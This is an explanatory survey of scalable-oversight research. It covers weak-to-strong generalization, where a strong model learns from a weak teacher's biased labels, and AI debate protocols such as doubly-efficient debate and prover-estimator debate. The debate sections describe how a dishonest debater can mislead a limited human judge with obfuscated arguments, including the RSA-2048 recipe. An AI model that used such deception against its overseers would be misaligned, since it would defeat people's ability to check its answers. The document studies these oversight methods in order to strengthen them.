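In the mathematical version, each concept is a linear function, and the base model (the strong model before finetuning) is a weighted average of them. The teacher uses a distorted version of the desired concept. Naive training fits the teacher's labels with a penalty of strength $\eta$ for moving away from the base model. With enough labels the student approaches

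$$\frac{\text{teacher}+\eta\cdot\text{base model}}{1+\eta}.$$

Both ingredients are biased, so in general no value of $\eta$ gives the truth. For example, suppose there are two concepts, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first is the desired one, and the base model gives each a weight of 1/2. Squared error is squared distance from the truth.

| Function | Position | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.40 |
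| Base model | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| Student after naive training, $\eta=1$ | (0.65, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.275 |
| Mixture of the two concepts nearest to the teacher | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |

The theorem shows that naive training does not converge to the truth, however many weak labels the student gets. It does not rule out gains, since the student still beats both its teacher and the base model.

The student in the last row can only mix concepts it already has, and it removes nearly all of the teacher's error. The misfit theorem applies here too, with misfit and gain both at 0.38. Charikar and colleagues agree with Somerstep and colleagues on the geometry but disagree with them about what finetuning allows the student to express. A student that can only mix concepts from pretraining cannot copy the third coordinate of the teacher's mistake, while one that can express any linear function copies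 it.

### Refining the labels

Nobody can read a language model's concepts directly to compute the nearest mixture, so Somerstep and colleagues approximate it by label refinement. They prompt the strong model with several weakly labelled examples and a new question. The model infers the task from the examples, which is called in-context learning, and writes a fresh answer. They then finetune the strong model on the fresh answers. Given examples in pirate style, GPT-3.5 answered the question about Billy the Kid in that style and correctly named Paul Newman.

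The theory assumes that the model weighs the concepts by Bayes' rule and treats the examples as independent. The weight on each wrong concept then shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The rate is proportional to the square of the correlation $c$ between the teacher's function and the true one, so if $c$ halves, the prompt needs four times as many examples for the same reduction.

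In the pirate experiments, four weak teacher models supplied answers to the student, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o graded the content and style of the student's replies from 1 to 10, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. The scores below are averages over the four teachers.

| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
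| Weak labels passed up through GPT-3.5 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak labels mixed with the student's own answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Passing labels up through an intermediate model, which had helped Burns and colleagues with chess, transferred the style but damaged the content. Somerstep and colleagues could not apply the confidence loss because they had no access to the model's weights, so they used a substitute as their third method. It preserved the content but transferred far less style, much as a larger $\eta$ would.

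In another test, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o-mini on short biographies of famous women that contained deliberate factual errors. Its accuracy score fell from 8.76 to 6.81 out of 10. When it was instead finetuned on versions it had first corrected itself, it scored 8.77. In mathematics, training on weak labels often made GPT-3.5 substantially worse, while training on refined labels improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of label.

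Somerstep and colleagues' results may differ from OpenAI's partly because they used different kinds of students and labels. They started from finished chatbots that were already accurate, so poor training data could easily make them worse. Their labels were also full written answers, which contain far more of a teacher's habits than the yes-or-no labels of the language tasks.

### Refinement is biased too

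In a 2025 sequel, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep and other colleagues showed that refined labels are also biased, because the limited number of examples in a prompt rarely rules out every wrong concept. If 5% of the weight stays on the wrong concept in the example above, the refined labels average (0.95, 0.05, 0), and training on more of them does not remove the remaining error of 0.005. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which the bias disappears only as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

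The sequel also describes a procedure that does converge to the truth:

1. Fit a mixture model to the strong model's own outputs, to recover its concepts.
2. Fit another to the weak labels, to find how much weight the teacher gives each concept.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the most similar concept of the strong model.
4. Combine the strong model's concepts with the teacher's weights.

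The procedure works only if the data determine the concepts uniquely and each of the teacher's distorted concepts is closer to its own counterpart than to any other. In one regression setting, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The sequel calls the procedure idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

In a small test of a simplified version on personas, the researchers treated the base model as a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. They sorted its outputs into clusters and finetuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak data. The model adopted the persona without losing accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely, while training on the weak data reduced accuracy. Separating two personas is much easier than separating correct from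 subtly incorrect reasoning.

### Supervision beyond human ability

Naive training works well when the student cannot easily express its teacher's mistakes, or when training stops before the student learns them. It fails when the mistakes are consistent and easy to copy. Burns and colleagues worry about imitation, which suggests that human supervisors' mistakes are probably closer to this second kind. On this point, the assumptions of Somerstep and colleagues therefore seem closer to the real problem than those of the more favourable theorems.

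Their remedy, however, assumes that no concept in the strong model fits the teacher's flawed answers better than the desired concept does, and human supervision may violate this assumption. A model trained on human text has very likely learned the concept "answer as a well-informed person would", which fits human labels better than "answer correctly" wherever people are wrong. More examples would then make the model more confident in the wrong concept. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is "obviously problematic for concept inference" and exclude it by assumption. The sequel's matching condition also excludes it.

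The two papers from May 2026 have a related problem, because their assumptions may not hold for knowledge that never appeared in human text. One assumes that pretraining has found a small subspace containing the target direction, and the other assumes that the main direction of the data is close to the truth. For such knowledge, the main direction may instead be what people believe. A model could still acquire this knowledge in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, but these theories don't show that a few human labels would be enough to draw it out.

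Oh and colleagues' image model suggests another way, in which the student need not have learned the hard signal beforehand. This requires examples that people can judge correctly and that also contain the features needed for problems they cannot judge. Short proofs may qualify if long proofs use the same kinds of steps. If superhuman work depends on ideas that never occur in anything people can check, the weak labels carry no information about those ideas.

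## What a limited judge can decide by watching a debate

Debate is meant to increase how much people can check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved its founding theorem, that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE by watching two debaters who play perfectly.

### A formula as a debate

Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ each be 0 or 1, and take the claim

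$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\quad (x=1\text{ or }y=1)\ \text{ and }\ (y\neq z).$$

In words, there exists an $x$ such that for all $y$ there exists a $z$ that makes both conditions true. The debaters can settle this with a game in which, going from left to right, Alice chooses the value of each "there exists" variable and Bob chooses the value of each "for all" variable. The judge then checks the two conditions using the three chosen values. Alice can always win by choosing $x=1$ and then making $z$ the opposite of Bob's $y$, so the claim is true. If she chose $x=0$ instead, Bob would choose $y=0$ and the first condition would fail.

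If "for all $y$" moves to the end, the claim begins $\exists x\,\exists z\,\forall y$. Alice then has to fix $z$ before Bob moves, so Bob can always win by setting $y=z$, and the claim is false. Any formula of this kind is true if Alice has a winning strategy and false if Bob has one.

With three variables, the judge could try all eight combinations. With 100 variables, there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, but the debate takes only 100 moves and one check.

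The number of moves determines which problems the judge can decide. With no debaters, the judge can decide only what a polynomial-time algorithm can. If Alice makes a single move, she is in effect supplying a proof, so the judge can decide the problems in NP. Complexity theorists believe that adding a reply by Bob gives a larger class, and that each further move enlarges it again. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula with alternating "there exists" and "for all". That rewriting is a textbook result, and Li and colleagues trace the idea behind it to 1981 work by Chandra and others. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to treat the two players as AI systems in training and the judge as their human supervisor.

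### Settling a long calculation by halving

A computation with limited memory can still run for an exponential number of steps. To turn it into a short debate, Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the computation contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob chose. Alice's statements correspond to "there exists" and Bob's choices to "for all". After 100 rounds, a computation of $2^{100}$ steps is reduced to a single step that the judge can check.

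Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. In each round she has to split her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob chooses a wrong one.

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's number |
|---|---|---|
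| 0 to 63 | 18 | 19 |
| 32 to 63 | 7 | 8 |
| 48 to 63 | 3 | 4 |
| 56 to 63 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 to 63 | 1 | 2 |
| 62 to 63 | 0 | 1 |
| 63 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up in each round and that 63 is not prime, since it is 7 × 9.

Bob's task is much harder, because he has to know which half is wrong. For all primes below $2^{100}$, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly $2^{50}$ steps, or about a million billion. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real machine-learning systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

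### When the judge has to ask a person

In these examples the final check was a calculation. In the tasks that motivate debate, a person may have to answer the final question, such as whether a contract clause is fair, and no program defines the right answer. A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when the debaters and the judge can all consult an oracle. Here the oracle is human judgment.

The PSPACE theorem relativizes. In the formula above, one could replace the condition $y\neq z$ with "a competent lawyer would accept version $y$ of the first clause alongside version $z$ of the second". Alice and Bob would choose their moves as before, and the judge would ask a lawyer one question at the end. The proof doesn't depend on how the lawyer reaches an answer.

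Some of the best-known results about checking a powerful machine do not relativize, meaning that they can fail when the computation is allowed to consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time judge can decide all of PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, with no opponent. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, replacing "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$ and "not $x$" with $1-x$. The judge then tests the resulting formula at random numbers, such as $x=17$. This requires a formula that has a value at those numbers, as $1-x$ does. A lawyer's judgment of whether a contract is fair can't be tested this way, because it is undefined when the truth value of "the buyer has paid" is 17.

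A better proof would not remove this difficulty because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, the single-prover theorem is false when the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. With a competing debater, a theorem of the same strength holds. A result that still holds when the computation can consult any black box is said to relativize. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any such result to be relevant to AI safety. The single-prover proofs by Chen and colleagues do relativize, but only with extra assumptions about the task or the black box.

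### How much of the debate the judge has to read

"Polynomial time" is a generous limit for a human judge, since $n^3$ steps on a long document could take longer than a lifetime. *Debate is efficient with your time*, published in February 2026 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, measures the judge's work more directly. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. The debate can be any length.

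Suppose that a circuit of $s$ gates computes the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits, and then three more bits: the value of that gate and its two inputs. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong given its inputs, so Bob has something to point to. If all her values are correct, any gate he picks will pass the check. The judge therefore needs to read at most

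$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. For a circuit of $10^{12}$ gates, $\log_2 s$ is 39.9, so the pointer takes 40 bits and the total is 43.

The same method reduces how much the judge must read in any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide. A circuit of $m$ gates can carry out the judge's final check. After the debate, Alice also writes down the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob points to an error. The judge then reads $\log_2 m+3$ bits instead of the whole debate. Since $m$ is at most about $n^a$ for some fixed power $a$, where $n$ is the length of the question, that is at most about $a\log_2 n+3$ bits. The main theorem is that PSPACE/poly consists of exactly the problems that a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not its content.

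Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only around 20 queries for inputs of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is $\log_2$ of a million and omits the factor $a$. If the judge's check takes $n^3$ gates, the pointer alone has 60 bits. The number of queries is still tiny compared with the length of the debate, but it depends on how complex the judge's check is.

No protocol can do much better than this. If a judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the ones before it, there are fewer than $2^\ell$ bits it might read. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must be able to read any of them, so $\ell$ must be greater than $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this limit by at most three bits.

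#### What a bit costs a person

Debate query complexity counts all bits equally, even though some are harder to judge than others. Of the 43 bits in the example, 40 are an address that a computer could look up, and the judge only really has to check one gate. If that gate were a question such as "is this clause fair?", the answer would still count as one bit even if it took a lawyer a week. The theorems do not include human judgments, and the paper lists their effect on the total as an open problem.

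A small step can also be difficult because of its vocabulary. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that narrows a proof thousands of pages long to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". Someone who has never heard of either could still check that the conclusion follows from the premises. The researchers expect readers to find this unsettling, and ask whether people are good at checking statements they don't understand and whether a debater could hide a flaw from them.

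The count also doesn't include the debaters' work. Alice has to write down a trillion values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. For the harder problems in PSPACE, both need computing power that no real system has.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection is to the assumption of unlimited computing power. If Bob can't count the primes in each half, he has to guess which half is wrong. When only one half is wrong each time, his chance of guessing correctly through 100 rounds is 1 in $2^{100}$. Alice would almost always win with a false answer, even if Bob knew it was false.

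An argument like this is called *obfuscated*: it leads to a false conclusion, but neither debater can feasibly find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, when both worked on debate at OpenAI. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two secret primes. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test shows that it does, without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues:

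1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
2. It has no prime factor above $X$.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell whether the number has a factor below a given $X$ could find the smaller factor by repeatedly halving the search range, after about 1,024 such answers. That would factor the number, which nobody is known to have done.

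Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into a million ranges and claim that each one contains no factor. At most two of those claims are false, so a random check has at most a 2 in a million chance of finding a false one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a judge, because an honest argument based on the fast test looks quite different. But they gave a recipe that works for any false claim $F$. The dishonest debater picks a statement $A$ that both sides consider equally likely to be true or false, and asserts "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Together these imply $F$, and exactly one of them is false. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After 20 levels there are about a million assertions, and only one is false, but each is equally likely to be the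 false one.

Researchers had known for years that debate might fail when perfect play takes too much computation. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could cause this failure in ordinary arguments. Barnes, then a researcher there, discussed the experiments in an interview with Filan (2021). The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they had been studying. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, and an error in any of many steps could have overturned them. A dishonest debater could reply that the honest side's argument must contain a mistake somewhere too, and the judge had no clear way to tell the two cases apart. The evidence was informal, since Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether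 other experts could find the flaws.

The PSPACE theorem did not predict this because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can find any flaw. Later theorists had to change the theorem's assumptions to account for the results of the human debates.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind limited the honest debater to polynomial time and left the dishonest one unlimited. They define success with two conditions:

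- *Completeness*: if the true answer is yes, an Alice who follows the protocol wins with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- *Soundness*: if the true answer is no, a Bob who follows the protocol keeps Alice's chance of winning to at most $s$, whatever she does.

They require $c$ to be above one half and $s$ below it. The central claim of the original proposal is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and a protocol that meets these conditions makes that claim a theorem for a particular kind of task.

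The task must be one that an explicit procedure can solve in $T$ steps, where each step is either a simple operation or a question about human judgment. The protocol is then:

1. Alice writes out the entire procedure as she carried it out, with the result of every step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads only what that step depends on and checks it, asking a person at most one question.

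This is the same idea as in the circuit protocol, which came later. An honest Bob carries out the procedure himself and compares his results with Alice's. If her answer is wrong, their results must differ somewhere, and the first difference is a step she got wrong. An obfuscated argument cannot work here because Alice may use only steps that Bob can also carry out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a long legal contract written by a language model. Small errors matter in such documents, and the paper cites cases in which misplaced commas cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. Alice predicts a lawyer's verdict on each passage. Bob points to one of her predictions, and a lawyer reads that passage. Alice loses if the lawyer disagrees with her prediction. Without the debate, lawyers would have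 to judge all 10,000 passages to provide one training signal.

Debate reduces the lawyer's reading only if the lawyer can assess each passage from a small part of the contract. If the fairness of clause 14.2 depends on all the other clauses, the question to the lawyer has to include the whole contract. The theorem allows for this, because the judge's time grows with the question's length $l$, but the lawyer then has as much to read as before.

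| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole debate | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | Constant |
| Judge reads selected parts | $T\log T$ | $l\log T$ | Constant |
| People's answers vary | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+l\log T$ | $K^2$ |

All entries omit constant factors. $S$ is the amount of memory the procedure uses. The first version uses the halving method, and the second uses the three-step protocol above. In both, the honest side always wins, so $c=1$ and $s=0$.

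### When people disagree

The first two versions assume that a question always gets the same answer, but lawyers can disagree about the same clause. When answers are random, Alice can cheat by choosing the outcome of each uncertain step so that each one looks plausible by itself but the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 but left it open.

The 2023 protocol solves this problem by taking that choice away from Alice. At each step, she states a probability, for example that 75% of people would say a clause is fair. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is at most 0.75, the step counts as "fair". As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot influence the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks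 Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then polls people on that question, and Alice loses if her probability is too far from the poll result.

The number of people polled grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the procedure is. If every answer's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final verdict shifts by less than $K\delta$. In this version, $c$ is 3/5 and $s$ is 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

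Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of human judgment as constant when $K$ is constant, but with the figures printed in their protocol, a $K$ of 1 requires a poll of about 20 million answers. They also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different constants. Better constants could shrink the poll only so far, because the protocol compares Alice's probability with the poll to within 1/600 when $K$ is 1, and even an ordinary poll with that margin of error takes about 350,000 answers.

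This version works poorly for the contract. If the procedure asks one reader about each of 10,000 passages and accepts the contract only if all of them approve, small drops in approval add up across the passages, and $K$ can be as high as 10,000. The poll would then need at least 100 million answers, while asking a reader about every passage takes only 10,000. Using the majority verdict of about 100 readers on each passage would lower $K$ to about 4, if nine readers in ten would approve each passage. But with the printed constants, the poll would still need more than 300 million answers, compared with a million for carrying out the procedure directly. So for contracts, the large saving is proved only on the assumption that competent readers always agree.

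### Problems without a procedure that people can check

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the honest debater can write out a procedure of polynomial length in which a person could check every step. In a further version, the honest debater can find a solution by any means, as long as they can also write out an argument for it that people could check in full, given enough time. To answer whether caffeine improves learning in college students, for example, they might propose a plan for reviewing the research, justify each part of the plan and then carry it out. This version covers problems like those in NP, with human judgment included in the check.

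The theory of debate doesn't cover answers that a model knows only from patterns in its data. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident that an approach to a problem will fail but unable to give reasons a layperson could check. A language model may learn many such patterns from more text than anyone could read. Barnes and Christiano suspected that many important decisions depend on this kind of knowledge.

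*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) argues that such knowledge can, in principle, always be broken down into steps that people can judge, because human judgment and the model's thinking are both computations, and one kind of computer can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But reproducing a network's arithmetic one multiplication at a time would show a person only what the network outputs, not whether the output is true. Brown-Cohen and Irving's own concern is that even a polynomial slowdown can be far too large, since the version that people can check might be as long as the model's entire training data.

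An obvious remedy is to explain only the steps in dispute. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. Alice could instead write down her 1,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. If the explanation had more levels, the saving would be far greater.

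But this brings obfuscated arguments back. Alice can now include steps whose answers neither debater knows, such as whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a certain range. If exactly one of her 1,000 steps is false and Bob can't tell which, he has to explore all of them, and the saving disappears. Brown-Cohen and Irving tried letting Bob expose Alice's ignorance by testing her on similar questions that he had built so that he secretly knew the answers. This works for factoring, but they found other problems where Bob cannot feasibly create such questions. Later protocols avoid obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to split her claim so that a few wrong steps could not change the conclusion.

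## Stable decompositions as an answer to obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument works because one false step, hidden among many true ones, is enough to support a false conclusion. Two newer protocols therefore require arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few steps were wrong. If the conclusion of such an argument is false, a substantial share of its steps must be false too, so an honest opponent has a fair chance of exposing the argument without knowing where the flaws are.

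### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
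2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim.
4. Random draws from these probabilities decide which sub-claims count as true, and so whether the claim does. On average, Alice gains if the outcome departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
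5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person's verdict on the remaining sub-claim replaces the random draws.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. In earlier protocols Bob had to choose which sub-claim to attack, but here Alice chooses, and she gains only if she can find an error in Bob's numbers.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 1,000 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 0.1% chance of being the false one. The sub-claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and she earns almost nothing. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare Bob to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function, who can be confident that it contains bugs without being able to point to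 one.

This defence fails if Alice knows more than Bob. If she knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick it, say that Bob's 99.9% was too high, and collect nearly the full reward for exposing the flaw in her own argument. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the result wouldn't hold if Alice were stronger or very different.

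### The stability assumption

An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most $\delta$. The decomposition is stable with constant $\rho$ if the probability these estimates imply for the main claim is then off by at most $\rho\delta$.

To see why she needs this, take a true claim with $\rho=4$ that Alice splits once before a person checks a sub-claim. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each time, so they are 1 for the opening reward, 4 for the consistency check and 16 for the person's verdict. Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of 20%, which lowers Alice's expected opening reward by 0.8. He can then continue in two ways:

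- If he gives honest probabilities for the sub-claims, they imply that the claim is true. The inconsistency of 0.8 costs him 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.
- If he keeps his story consistent, his estimates must imply an 80% chance that the claim is false. By stability, he must be wrong by at least 0.2 on some sub-claim. Alice picks that one, and the person's verdict costs him 16 × 0.2 = 3.2.

Mixing the two does no better, so the lie costs Bob at least 2.4 overall.

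If the argument is instead a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, Bob can give each step a 0.8% chance of being the only false one, which again adds up to an 80% chance that the claim is false. His expected loss from the person's verdict is now only 16 × 0.008, or about 0.13, so he gains by lying and the honest Alice loses. Raising the stakes a hundredfold each round would protect her, but her guaranteed reward would then be tiny compared with the stakes of the last round.

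Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when each step depends on fuzzy human judgment. They point out that scientists who pool many studies often leave out one study at a time to see how much the conclusion changes.

The definition of a stable decomposition has changed since 2025. The first version required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in the sub-claims. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes objected that this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised analysis allows such arguments by letting errors grow by a factor of $\rho$, with a penalty that rises with $\rho$.

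### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable if each human judgment it needs has enough independent supporting evidence. Alice replaces each judgment with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence, a technique that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each of five independent pieces is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, but if all five depend on the same dataset, the majority may be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single piece.

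The protocol cannot check this independence, and no number of questions about the individual pieces would establish it. One of the protocol's main attractions, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress, is that it needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because Bob can avoid losing to a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable. But if developers use voting to make arguments stable, safety does depend on independence, because a vote over correlated evidence can give a wrong answer that the debate then treats as correct.

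### The guarantee and its two weaknesses

Set the stakes of the last round to 1 and let $d$ be the number of times Alice splits a claim. On questions with a stable decomposition whose sub-claims she can answer, an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

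where $a$ is the share of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as Bob does more work. An Alice who is right 90% of the time can therefore earn only about 90% of the honest payoff. Because developers know the honest payoff in advance, they could notice that training has failed if Alice earns less.

The first weakness is that this guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose that 1% of questions have no stable decomposition, that Alice cannot answer the sub-claims on another 1%, and that $\eta$ and the remaining imperfection in training each equal 1% of the honest payoff. The theorem then implies that a trained Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, but those could include the questions on which a wrong answer does the most damage.

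The second weakness is that the guarantee holds only in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. In equilibrium, the follower responds as well as possible, and the leader has chosen the best strategy given that the follower will do so. Here Alice leads and Bob follows, so a strategy with which Bob defeats one dishonest Alice may lose to another.

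The proof constructs Bob by starting from uniform guesses and correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, until she no longer can. Nobody could run this construction in practice, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but not that training will find him. The bound on his size contains a factor of at least $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is at least about a million, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits each claim into very few parts. For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response to her.

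### Sampling the evidence

In October 2026, Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now also states which are true. Bob can either reject the split as too sensitive to errors or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round.

In the main example, an AI agent has written a social-science paper, and Alice defends the paper's claim that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the published papers as meeting that test. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so at least one sixth of all the papers are wrongly on her list. One sixth is a quarter of two thirds, so Bob can pick a paper from her list at random, knowing nothing about the papers, and have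 at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false entry.

If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him reject this argument as too sensitive, and Alice loses immediately. For a field of 99 papers, the exact figures are:

| Papers Alice lists as supporting | False entries needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a false entry |
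|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | At least 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | At least 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |

The third column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure that complexity theorists had already used to study how many questions a randomized checker must ask. To define it for any kind of argument, call a set of sub-claims *overturning* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse her conclusion. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$ so that every overturning set has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights:

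$$\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every overturning set } B.$$

When Alice lists 66 papers, every overturning set contains at least 17 of them. It is therefore enough to give each listed paper a weight of 1/17 and the rest zero, which makes the sum 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion instead requires all 99 sub-claims to be true, each sub-claim is an overturning set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 99.

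Bob also uses the weights to sample, picking each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form an overturning set, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. That set has weight at least 1 and the total weight is at most $\rho$, so Bob picks one of her false answers with probability at least $1/\rho$.

The revised paper on prover-estimator debate proves that fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest constant for which a decomposition is stable. The same quantity therefore measures how far errors in the sub-claims can spread and how hard they are to catch by sampling. A stable argument can still contain a few essential premises. If the conclusion requires one particular premise as well as a majority of the papers, and Alice lists 66 of them, the premise adds a weight of 1 and raises the sensitivity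 only from 3.9 to 4.9.

### The cost of finding a lie

After Bob picks a sub-claim, Alice splits it in the same way, and after $d$ rounds a person judges the one that remains. If her original answer was wrong, each round has a chance of at least $1/\rho$ of passing a false claim on to the next. She therefore loses with probability at least

$$\frac1\rho\times\frac1\rho\times\dots\times\frac1\rho=\rho^{-d},$$

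and it takes on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to catch her. With 99 sub-claims per round, a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 4³ = 64. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would mean checking 99³ = 970,299.

Running 64 debates catches a false answer about 63% of the time, and catching it 99% of the time takes 293 debates. If people never make mistakes, an honest Alice never loses a debate, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. But if their verdicts contradicted an honest Alice on 1% of questions, she would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time.

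The number of debates needed also grows quickly with depth. At a sensitivity of 4, an argument ten levels deep needs about a million debates. That is far fewer than the roughly $10^{20}$ checks needed for exhaustive verification with 99 sub-claims per level, but running them would still take a lot of resources.

Most of the saving is in the debaters' work. As Li and colleagues point out, the doubly-efficient protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues could settle the same dispute by asking a person one question, but the debaters would have to work through the entire tree of 970,299 sub-claims. Under the new rules, Alice answers 99 sub-claims in each of three rounds, or 297 per debate. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer them directly, without first breaking each one down completely.

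Bob's work is also easy when the conclusion is a majority vote, since the weights follow from counting. For an arbitrary rule, the minimization has one constraint for every overturning set, and 99 sub-claims can have up to about $2^{99}$ such sets. The protocol is therefore practical only if the rule for combining sub-claims has a simple structure that Bob can use.

### Honesty on every question

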